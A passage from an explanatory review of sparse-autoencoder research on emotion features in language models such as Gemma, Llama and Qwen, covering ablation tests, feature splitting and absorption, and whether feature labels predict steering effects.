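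Other results suggest that the late features mainly produce the answer. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers divided the features into three groups by depth and rescaled one group at a time. Rescaling the first group raised macro-F1 from 0.55 to only 0.56, and rescaling the second raised it to 0.57. Rescaling the last group raised it to 0.63, and adding the other groups made almost no difference. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, traced emotion inference to specific regions of the model, which Shu and colleagues summarise as mainly the middle layers. The model may infer the emotion in the middle layers and prepare the word for it in later ones.

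Only some of the features have automatic labels that match the emotion. The earlier version lists several late features in Gemma 2 2B that affect the "fear" logit and are labelled for fear and anxiety, but also one labelled for legal and regulatory concerns. A feature labelled for punctuation and formatting affects "anger", and one labelled for figures in financial reports affects both "joy" and "sadness". Some of these labels may be wrong, but ablation can also pick up features that have little to do with the emotion, because it selects them for their effect on a word.

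Shu and colleagues tested whether the gains from rescaling depend on telltale words in the texts. Filtering out these words and balancing the emotions left 1,332 texts. Rescaling raised macro-F1 on these texts from 0.54 to 0.65, about as much as on the full dataset. This is good evidence that the rescaled features don't just help the model copy an emotion word from the text. Shu and colleagues don't say whether the 1,332 texts exclude those used to fit the multipliers, so the exact size of the gain is less certain.

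The filter changes the words in the text but not in the answer, so it can't rule out a feature that only produces the answer. It also doesn't remove words that only go with an emotion, such as "funeral" or "spoiled", so a model could still get from "funeral" to "sadness" by association.

A better test would use answers other than the word "fear". Researchers could remove the fear features and check whether the logits of "terrified" and "scared" fall along with that of "fear". They could have the model choose from a lettered list, reordering the letters for each text so that promoting the word "fear" would not directly help. Or they could ask whether the passenger in the turbulence example is likely to book another flight soon. If removing the fear features changed that answer, the features would have to represent more than the name of the emotion.

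### Held-out texts and random controls

The study also chooses and evaluates the features with the same measure. Shu and colleagues select features because removing them changes the logit of "fear", then report that removing them changes answers of "fear". They describe separate training and test texts for rescaling features, but not for selecting or ablating them.

Selecting and testing features on the same texts probably doesn't exaggerate the result much, because a feature's average effect over many texts contains little chance variation. Using the same measure for both is a bigger problem, because it almost guarantees some effect on the answers, but it doesn't guarantee the size of that effect or the differences between emotions. The transplant results are less circular, because the researchers didn't select features for their ability to change the answer on other texts.

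The study also reports no test with random features. Removing three or four other features that fire equally strongly at the same layer would show how often answers change just because the intervention disturbs the residual stream. This control matters most when the model's top answer has only a small lead.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, used held-out texts and random controls, but they studied neurons, attention heads and emotion vectors instead of SAE features. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Their main model was the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 480 short first-person accounts of everyday events without emotion words, and another 480 for testing. They instructed the model to reply in anger, sadness or another emotion, built emotion vectors from its activations, and found the neurons and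 heads that contributed most to each vector.

On the test set, removing two to four of these neurons per layer sharply reduced the residual stream's projection onto the emotion vector, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. This result is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the neurons for pushing the stream in that direction.

Their second test avoids the problem because it measures the tone of the model's replies, which doesn't depend on the logit of one emotion word. A surprised reply, for example, can begin with "Whoa" and never contain the word "surprise". They removed the instruction to express an emotion, added the activity typical of that emotion to the selected neurons and heads, and let the model write. GPT-4o-mini judged that the tone matched the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering with emotion vectors. The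 difference was largest for surprise, at 100% against 68%.

This evidence concerns how the model expresses emotions, and the model may recognise them by other means. The results may also vary between models. In Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary steering with emotion vectors produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but each of the four unpleasant emotions less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist them.

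Researchers could use the same kind of outcome to test the features that Shu and colleagues found. For example, they could remove Gemma's fear features while it replies to the passenger from the turbulence example, then remove equally active random features in a second run. If only the first reply lacked reassurance, that would be much better evidence that the model uses these features to represent fear.

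## How finely emotion features split

One SAE may have a single feature for sadness, while a larger SAE trained on the same model has separate features for grief, loneliness and disappointment. Researchers call this feature splitting. The number of features an emotion has, or shares with another emotion, may therefore depend on the SAE as well as on the language model.

### From one sadness feature to several

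The first well-known example of feature splitting involves base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, rather than emotion. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64. In a larger SAE it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

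Sadness could split in the same way. Suppose a model represents sadness in general along a direction s, and adds g for grief, l for loneliness or p for disappointment. All four have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. At the end of a sentence about a widow at a graveside, the residual stream might be

x = 3s + 3g

A small SAE with one feature along s would rebuild this as 3s, with a squared error of 9. A larger SAE has room for features along s + g, s + l and s + p, so it can rebuild each kind of text exactly with one active feature. The table shows which feature would fire in three possible SAEs.

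| Text | Small SAE | Larger SAE, fully split | Larger SAE, grief absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widow at a graveside | "sadness" | "grief" | "grief" |
| A student who eats alone every evening | "sadness" | "loneliness" | "sadness" |
| A runner who misses the final by a second | "sadness" | "disappointment" | "sadness" |

In the fully split SAE, no feature fires on all three texts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same outcome for punctuation. An SAE can learn separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but no feature for punctuation in general, even if the model relies on the general category.

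*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting by the inputs on which features fire. The narrow features should together fire on roughly the same inputs as the broad feature they split from, with almost no input firing more than one of them. Emotion features may not meet the second condition, since a widow can be both grieving and lonely.

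### Why a sadness feature may miss grief

Absorption, described earlier with the "negative" feature that misses disgust, is harder to notice. In the last column of the table, the general sadness feature remains but doesn't fire on grief. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

An SAE with one feature along s and another along g needs both to rebuild the widow's text. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02. If the grief feature's direction changes to s + g, that feature can rebuild x alone, and the penalty falls to 0.01 with no loss of accuracy. The sadness feature then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would include s twice. The encoder can do this by subtracting the grief component from the sadness component, which gives 3 − 3 = 0 for the widow and 3 − 0 = 3 for the lonely student.

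Absorption can also be partial. If the widow's text gives 5s + 3g, the grief feature supplies 3s + 3g and the sadness feature activates at 2 to supply the rest. Someone who used that activation to measure sadness would rate the widow as less sad than the student, whose text activates the feature at 3.

Chanin and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the narrower one.

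Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, feature 6510 fires on most words that begin with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word, 1085, fires instead. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. When they prompted the model for the first letter of "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect almost vanished when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature.

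Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is.

All these tests concern spelling, so applying them to sadness is an inference. "Short" always begins with S, but a grieving person may be numb or relieved instead of sad. A grief feature that always added sadness would reconstruct texts about such people badly, so absorption may be less complete for emotions. If absorption does occur, ablating a sadness feature on a text about a funeral could change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent sadness there. Researchers could check for this by training a linear probe for sadness, collecting the sad texts that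 the probe detects but the feature doesn't fire on, and looking at which other features fire on them.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to preserve the general features. Training divides the dictionary into nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. If the smallest group contains "sadness" but not "grief", the sadness feature has to fire on the widow's text, because nothing else in that group can represent her sadness. Two features in the same group can still absorb one another. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that this design separated concepts substantially better than others, but did slightly worse on standard measures such as reconstruction. Google used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, but not for the original Gemma Scope.

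### Larger SAEs also add and merge features

A larger SAE can learn new features as well as split existing ones. Leask and colleagues tested for this by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

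One study compared SAEs of different sizes, eight on GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features and two on Gemma 2 2B. When the GPT-2 SAE grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger SAE's features had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that fires on "make sure". A small SAE may therefore lack a loneliness feature either because its sadness feature covers loneliness or because the SAE doesn't represent loneliness at all.

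Larger SAEs can also merge features. A small SAE might represent a blue square with one feature for "blue" and one for "square", while a larger SAE might use a single "blue square" feature, so that one feature is active instead of two. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

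As a test of these parts, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the features unexplained. A "grief" feature might similarly combine sadness, death and family, in which case it would be no more basic than the features it combines.

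### Several features for one emotion

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* reports multiple features for some emotions, such as three for calmness and two for boredom in Llama, which could be a result of splitting. Each of the calmness features (61555, 102986 and 83334) produced calm in three out of three scenes. Presa and Oliveira say that such features represent different aspects of an emotion, but they don't explain how the three calmness features differ. Comparing the texts on which each one fires would show whether they respond to different aspects of calmness or duplicate one another.

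SAE features also may not match the words people use for emotions. Presa and Oliveira first catalogued Llama feature 101277 as boredom, but it promotes words such as "tired", "defeat" and "bleak", and the judges labelled five of its seven scenes as sadness. "Resignation" might describe it better than "boredom" or "sadness".

Joy took two features in Llama but only one in Gemma, which may be because Gemma's SAE merged two simpler features into one. However, Llama's SAE allows fewer active features per token (50, compared with an average of 81 in Gemma's), which should make merging more likely in Llama. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because single features also produced joy in Llama under other judging criteria.

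Getting Llama to write about adoration took three features: one for romance, the reverent voice from the joy recipe, and the "show, don't tell" feature. Judges found adoration in 12 of 15 votes and joy in 3. Without the "show, don't tell" feature, adoration stayed at 12 votes but joy rose to 8. Presa and Oliveira chose this recipe from five, and only one of its three scenes passed when the judges had to choose among fifteen emotions. The result shows that these features can be combined to write about adoration, but it is weak evidence that Llama normally represents adoration this way.

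### Kinds of joy, disgust and sadness

Shu and colleagues looked for subtypes among the features they had selected by ablation. They grouped the features for joy, disgust and sadness by activation pattern, using k-means clustering, which sorts items into a preset number of groups. They then read the texts that activated each group most strongly.

| Model and emotion | Texts for the first group | Texts for the second group |
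|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, joy | Visiting an aquarium with a boyfriend, singing with a band, winning a race | University places, exam results, money for a planned purchase |
| Llama 3.1 8B, joy | Seeing a distant partner again, a night swim at summer camp, recovering from depression | University places, exam results, a favourite team winning the cup |
| Gemma 2 2B, disgust | A spoiled pistachio, someone eating live worms | A cruel soldier, a man neglecting his family, someone spitting in the street |

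They interpret the first joy group as social or experiential joy and the second as joy at an achievement or reward. This interpretation fits Llama fairly well. In Gemma, at least four of the first group's eight top texts also describe achievements, such as winning a race and finishing a long hike. Six of the second group's eight concern education, so that group may respond to news about education more than to a particular kind of joy.

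For disgust, the proposed division is between physical contamination and violations of social norms. All eight top texts in the contamination group involve food or eating, so the features might instead separate disgust at food from other disgust. Testing them on a text about a festering wound would help distinguish these two readings, because it involves contamination but no food. Larger models divided disgust further. The number of SAE features can't explain this in the Gemma models, because all the Gemma SAEs in the study have 16K features.

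Most of the sadness groups overlapped around loss, including absence, separation and bereavement. They showed no clear split between grief, loneliness and disappointment like the one in the invented example, though a wider SAE might.

K-means divides features into groups even when no natural groups exist, and the interpretation of each group is based on reading a few of its texts. The evidence for subtypes is therefore suggestive. It is strongest for disgust in Gemma and joy in Llama.

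### Features that emotions share

Anger and disgust have more features in common than any other pair in the study. Shu and colleagues measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In Gemma 2 2B they selected 13 features for anger and 38 for disgust, and report an index of 0.19. Eight shared features would give this result:

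J = 8 / (13 + 38 − 8) = 8/43 ≈ 0.19

Eight shared features would be 62% of the anger set and 21% of the disgust set, even though the index is only 0.19. With sets of these sizes, the index couldn't exceed 0.34 (13/38), even if every anger feature were also a disgust feature.

The average index for anger and disgust is 0.12 across all models and SAEs, and about 0.065 for the Gemma 3 12B models. Larger models may separate the two emotions better, but Google also trained the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 SAEs differently. Joy and surprise have an average index of 0.05.

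The selection method affects these figures because it discards features whose effects are spread over many emotions. A feature that affected only anger and disgust, in equal measure, would have a normalised entropy of ln 2/ln 6 = 0.39, and the method would probably keep it. A feature that affected anger, disgust, fear and sadness equally would have a normalised entropy of 0.77, and the method would probably discard it. The index may therefore miss features for unpleasant emotion in general.

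Features for different emotions can also fire on the same texts. Shu and colleagues averaged the activations of each emotion's features on every text, then correlated these averages across texts. The correlation was 0.48 for anger and disgust, and 0.30 for joy and surprise.

Shared features contribute to these correlations automatically. For example, the average set sizes are about 40 for anger and 72 for disgust, and 12 shared features would give an index of 12/100 = 0.12. If all the features fired independently and varied equally, the shared ones alone would produce a correlation of

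r = 12 / √(40 × 72) = 0.22

This rough estimate suggests that anger and disgust features that aren't shared also tend to fire together. Recalculating the correlation without the shared features would test this directly.

The overlap also appears in the model's answers. When Shu and colleagues transplanted disgust features into other texts, the answer often changed to "anger" instead of "disgust".

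Some of the overlap may come from the texts, since each has only one emotion label but may express two. Someone who reports disgust at a soldier's cruelty is probably angry as well, and good news is often surprising. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from how the models represent emotions. They could compare anger features with the two disgust groups separately. Spoiled food rarely makes people angry, so an overlap that remained for that group would be harder to attribute to mixed emotions.

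### The model's divisions or the SAE's

For each Gemma 3 model, the number of emotion features Shu and colleagues selected depended heavily on which of two SAEs of the same width they used.

| Model | SAE with more active features | SAE with fewer active features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 313 | 134 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 322 | 186 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 437 | 170 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 518 | 161 |

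The model is the same in each row, so these numbers don't measure how many emotion concepts it has. They are also totals across all layers, and SAEs at neighbouring layers may detect the same direction.

The choice of SAE can reverse how an emotion ranks. In the 12B chat model, the sparser SAE gives 20 fear features, the fewest of the six emotions, and their average effect of 2.07 logits is the strongest. The other SAE gives 103 fear features, and their average effect of 0.20 logits is the weakest.

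Other patterns are more stable. Disgust features have the weakest average effect in ten of the eleven combinations of model and SAE, and fear ranks first or second in nine. But a weak average effect can result from splitting. If a disgust feature that adds 0.9 logits on every disgust text splits into three narrower features, each covering a third of the texts, the average effect of each is only 0.3 logits. Removing all the selected features together avoids most of this problem, and disgust still showed the smallest loss. Disgust therefore probably does have weaker features in these models, at least for producing the answer "disgust".

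The features an SAE learns also depend on the random starting values of its weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131K features on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared about 30% of their features. The study wasn't about emotion, and features for common concepts may be more stable than those for rare ones. Still, finding three calmness features in one SAE is weak evidence that another SAE trained on the same model would also have three.

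Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of a model's basic concepts, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. In their emotion study, Shu and colleagues don't separate the effect of SAE width from the effect of the model, because only the Llama SAEs have 32K features. They report similar trends at the two widths and didn't test much wider SAEs.

Gemma 2 2B would allow a cleaner comparison, since Gemma Scope covers each of its layers at more than one width. Researchers could run the same search for joy and disgust features at one layer for each width, ideally with several seeds. If most of these SAEs separated disgust at contamination from disgust at cruelty, the division would probably reflect a distinction in the model, but boundaries that moved with every new SAE would reflect the dictionary more than the model.

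## Whether a feature's label predicts what steering it does

A feature's label usually describes the texts on which the feature fires, but researchers often use it to predict what steering will produce. This prediction can be wrong. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire on news of a death and make the model write "I'm so sorry for your loss". "Grief" would be a fair label for its inputs, but someone who steered with it to make the model express grief might get condolences instead.

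A feature's label can fail to predict what steering it does because the encoder row that determines when the feature fires is separate from the decoder direction that steering adds. Later layers also transform what steering adds, so even the words a feature promotes through the logit lens may not match the text the model writes.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The two descriptions together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest by itself.

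One study compared three sources of labels for features in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small. The first was the passages that activate a feature most strongly. The second was the tokens that its decoder direction promotes through the logit lens. The third was the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random pieces of text.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model read only the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A judge who saw the label had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third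 of the time.

Labels based on activating passages did better than labels based on outputs on the input test and worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Labels that combined all three sources beat labels from any single source on both tests. A label based on activating passages therefore partly describes a feature's effects but leaves out a good deal.

Both tests are lenient for emotion features. The label "unpleasant emotion" would probably pass the input test for a sadness feature, because the neutral sentences might be about gardening. It would probably pass the output test too if the random features produced text about software. A test of the label "sadness" should use texts about boredom, fear and loneliness for comparison.

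### How rarely one feature scores high on both

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an input score and an output score. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most through the logit lens. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that also appear among those 20. For the output score, they steer strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank r among V tokens in the vocabulary and probability p, then

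P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Suppose steering with a sadness feature raises the probability that the next token is "sad" from close to zero to 0.4, making it the most likely token. The output score is then about 0.4.

One of their examples, a feature at layer 8, fires on the word "primary" and, judging by the logit lens, also promotes it. Its input score is 0.82 but its output score is only 0.000005. Strong steering made the model write "school school school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The logit lens is misleading here because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Near the start of the network, a direction that matches "primary" mostly represents the current word, not the next one. An early feature for "afraid" might similarly make the model write "of" rather than anything frightening. By contrast,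 a feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, which matches the tokens it promotes.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at every layer, 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Between these two regions, both scores are usually low. Few features score high on both.

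Liu and Deng found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B from the weights alone. They compared each feature's encoder weights with the vectors that represent input tokens. Many features in the first layers respond to a coherent group of tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Features that promote such a group show the opposite pattern.

Emotion features often come from the middle layers, where neither score is informative. Those in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, for example, are about halfway through Llama and Gemma. Low scores there don't show that a feature is meaningless, because both scores depend on the same 20 tokens. Llama's sadness feature, 86564, promotes mostly unreadable fragments, so its output score would probably be low. Yet steering with it produced sadness in all five test scenes.

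The output score helps in choosing features for steering. Arad and colleagues counted how often a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Choosing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This result is partly circular because the score and the outcome are both based on the same tokens. Their results on a benchmark with an independent judge, described below, are better evidence.

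### Emotion features that steer to another emotion

Most of the known mismatches between an emotion feature's label and its steering effect come from Presa and Oliveira. They based their labels on output, using the words that a feature promotes, but those words didn't always predict the emotion of the scene that Llama wrote when they steered with the feature.

| Llama feature | Words it promotes | Expected emotion | Emotion of the steered scenes |
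|---|---|---|---|
| 25003 | "Comedy", "comedian" | Amusement | Embarrassment in 2 of 3 |
| 101558 | "joke", "humor", "jest" | Amusement | Amusement in 3 of 3 |
| 64849 | "beauty" | Aesthetic appreciation | Awe |
| 115327 | "atmospheric", "feeling", "impact" | Unclear | Awe in 3 of 3 |
| 101277 | "tired", "defeat", "bleak" | Boredom, in an early version of the catalogue | Sadness in 5 of 7 |

The language model that rated the promoted words gave the comedy feature 10 out of 10 and the atmospheric feature 7, but the atmospheric feature produced its emotion more reliably. The comedy feature probably did worse because "comedy" names a profession and a genre, and stories about comedians often include a joke that fails. The words "joke" and "humor" are closer to what makes someone laugh.

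The boredom case, mentioned earlier, is different. The promoted words predicted the result, and only the label was wrong.

For the fifteen emotions that Presa and Oliveira added later, the rating of a feature's words in Gemma correlates at about 0.45 with the number of yes votes its scenes received. The nostalgia feature was rated 9 but received only 2 yes votes out of 12, while the craving feature was rated 4 and received 7. In Llama, the correlation across thirteen single features is about −0.1. That figure understates the ratings' usefulness, because the researchers had already replaced features that failed, and nearly all the rest received 8 to 10 votes out of 10. A good word list seems to help somewhat in finding a feature for an emotion, but it isn't enough to justify the label.

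The individual cases are suggestive at best because the samples are small. If a feature produces embarrassment in two of three scenes, its true rate could be from 9% to 99%, and a result of five in seven is compatible with a rate from 29% to 96%. The mismatch for "boredom" is therefore much better established than the one for comedy.

### The same feature at different strengths

Llama's feature for aesthetic appreciation (125847) produced that emotion in all three scenes at a steering strength of 8. At a strength of 14, the judges found confusion in all three. Gemma's first candidate feature for the same emotion (108735) produced confusion at both strengths tested.

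Presa and Oliveira suggest that aesthetic appreciation lies close to confusion in both models, so steering too strongly toward appreciation produces confusion instead. A simpler explanation is that strong steering made the text incoherent and the judges labeled it as confusion, as they did with incoherent text from one of the random control features. High strength doesn't always have this effect, since the horror and satisfaction features still produced the emotions they are labeled with in every scene at strength 12.

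Feature 48527, a rejected sadness feature in Gemma, gives a more convincing example of a change from one emotion to another. Steering with it produced boredom at strengths of 400 and 800, but sadness at 1,200. Neither is known to be a default label for incoherent text. But there were only two scenes at each strength, so the boundary between the two emotions could be an accident of sampling.

Presa and Oliveira describe another Llama feature, 15034, as moving between joy and nostalgia. It had been the best candidate for both. But it got no votes for joy at a strength of 8, and the judges labelled its scenes nostalgia at 12, so these results fit a feature for nostalgia alone just as well.

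The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. At a strength of 4.5, Llama's "show, don't tell" feature (32213) gave a story more physical detail. When the researchers asked Llama about its inner experience, the same feature at the same strength made it describe its body as a story. At 7.5, the feature turned a scene into something like academic prose. A label based on the feature's effect on the story at 4.5 would not predict either of these results.

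### A random feature that passed as "confusion"

Feature 120000, the random control that scored six out of seven for confusion, would qualify as a confusion feature under Presa and Oliveira's rule. The judges had to choose one of twelve emotions, and "confusion" was probably the closest description of the incoherent text, although no one in the text was confused.

Adding an option for "incoherent or no clear emotion" would remove much of the problem. More random features are also needed as controls. If one of two random features passes as some emotion, the share of all features that would pass could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. If none of 50 passed, the share would probably be below about 7%.

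### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that researchers usually check a label under only one condition, by steering with one feature at one strength. They propose a grid of conditions in which researchers steer with a single feature, several features together, and a random direction that disturbs the residual stream by a similar amount, each at different positive and negative strengths.

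Most of their features don't concern emotion. They asked three small chat models questions such as "what fascinates you?" and looked for features that distinguish the answers from recipes and repair instructions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the main features are labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", and only the last is close to an emotion.

The researchers steered Qwen with the disclaimer feature at several strengths while it answered eight questions about its own nature. They took twelve samples per question at each strength.

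| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, relative to unsteered text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers that a standard check flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

With a disclaimer feature amplified at +500, Qwen often adopted a contemplative voice, although amplifying the feature should make disclaimers more common, or at least no rarer. In one answer, Qwen wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength had no repeated phrases and a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering.

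In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a disclaimer feature (3997) at a strength of 200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label predicts. It also raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which the label doesn't predict. The text stayed as varied as normal.

The Qwen label may have been too narrow. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the feature twice from unsteered answers, and both labels described introspective reflection without mentioning disclaimers. A contemplative voice is less surprising from a feature with that label. It's unclear how common such changes are. The researchers screened 50 features in Qwen, and their rule flagged only one, whose steered text was broken. They attribute this result to the model, which starts to repeat itself before a second voice can appear, and they give no estimate for features in general.

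**Several features at once.** Suppressing any one of the three Qwen features at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at that strength produced recipes with the usual headings but invented codes in place of ingredients. The three directions are nearly at right angles, so their sum has a length of 1.91, and the intervention moves the stream by

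500 × 1.91 ≈ 955

A fair comparison therefore needs random directions with a strength of about 1,000. The table compares how often each intervention produced these placeholder codes.

| Intervention in Qwen | Texts with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Suppressing the philosophy feature alone, with similar distortion | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, with similar distortion | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
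| Suppressing five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

Three of the six texts flagged for random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The codes therefore depend on which directions the researchers suppressed, as well as on how far they moved the residual stream. Suppressing random directions also broke 8.5% of texts by the standard check, compared with 4.2% for the three features together.

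The result is less clear in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing three features together damaged 5 of 24 answers to unrelated tasks (20.8%), and suppressing one feature with a similar total strength damaged 3 of 24 (12.5%). With so few answers, chance could easily explain the difference. Using random directions instead damaged none of 120 answers.

A tomato soup recipe depends on features labelled for philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, which would be hard to predict from the labels. The labels may describe when the features fire, but they leave out something the features do together. Emotion features could have a similar shared role, which single-feature ablations like those described earlier would miss.

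### Why standard checks miss repetitive text

Results at high steering strengths depend on recognising when steering has broken the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that a common automatic check often misses broken text. It flags a text only if it is very short, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row, so it can't catch text that keeps repeating a phrase.

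They therefore also measure the type–token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "I ponder on the nature of thought. I ponder on the nature of self" has 14 words, 8 of them different, so its ratio is 0.57. Longer texts tend to have lower ratios, so the researchers compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts. When they amplified the three Qwen features together on recipes and repair instructions, the ratio fell to 35% of its usual value. Every text was repetitive, but the standard check flagged none of them.

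Another common check uses the unsteered model to measure how surprising the steered text is. This check rates a real change of voice as worse than repetitive text, because repetition is easier to predict. Qwen's contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising as its normal ones. One feature made Qwen put commas between words, as in "I, as, have, no", but the resulting text was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal, so it passed the check.

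This problem also affects the method of Arad and colleagues, who choose each feature's steering strength by dividing the number of promoted tokens by a measure of surprise. A loop of "sad, sad, sad" could score well because it contains many promoted tokens and has low surprise. They reduce the risk by excluding strengths at which texts of up to 20 tokens contain more than three promoted tokens on average. A measure of variety would still help, both here and with Presa and Oliveira's judges, who accepted Gemma's loops of "and" and "angry" as anger.

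### AxBench and the replies to it

The best-known criticism of steering with SAE features comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency (a), following the instruction (b) and including the concept (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

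Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the score zero. For example, steering with a feature for China made the model answer a question about places to visit in Alabama with a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but a total score of zero.

The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, including those Arad and colleagues obtained after removing features with low output scores. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.

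| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages, as in emotion vectors | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from choosing better features. Part of that improvement did not come from the selection, because their scores were already higher than those in *AxBench* before they removed any features. In their own runs, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The selected features also seem to cover fewer concepts than the other methods had to handle, which makes the comparison with LoRA and the averages less fair.

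Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels are much of the problem. They matched features to topic tags that users had given posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it fires often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* uses one strength for all features.

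When used to steer Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums scored about as well as the reported LoRA result. On the concept rating alone, they nearly matched prompting. This is good evidence that a well-fitting input label can predict a feature's effects. It also complicates the view that a feature's input and output roles rarely coincide. Jørgensen and Hansen normally remove features with very low output scores, but skipping this step made only a modest difference.

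Their pipeline changes both the labels and the choice of features. To separate these effects, they restored the selected features' original Neuronpedia labels. These features still steered better than randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain comes from choosing better features. The comparison with LoRA is indirect because the LoRA score comes from the concepts in *AxBench*, and the tags are simpler than those concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels.

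The judge can also give a low score to a feature that does what its label predicts. A feature for ornithology made the model describe Walt Disney as a rather plain bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge scored this answer zero on whether it included the concept.

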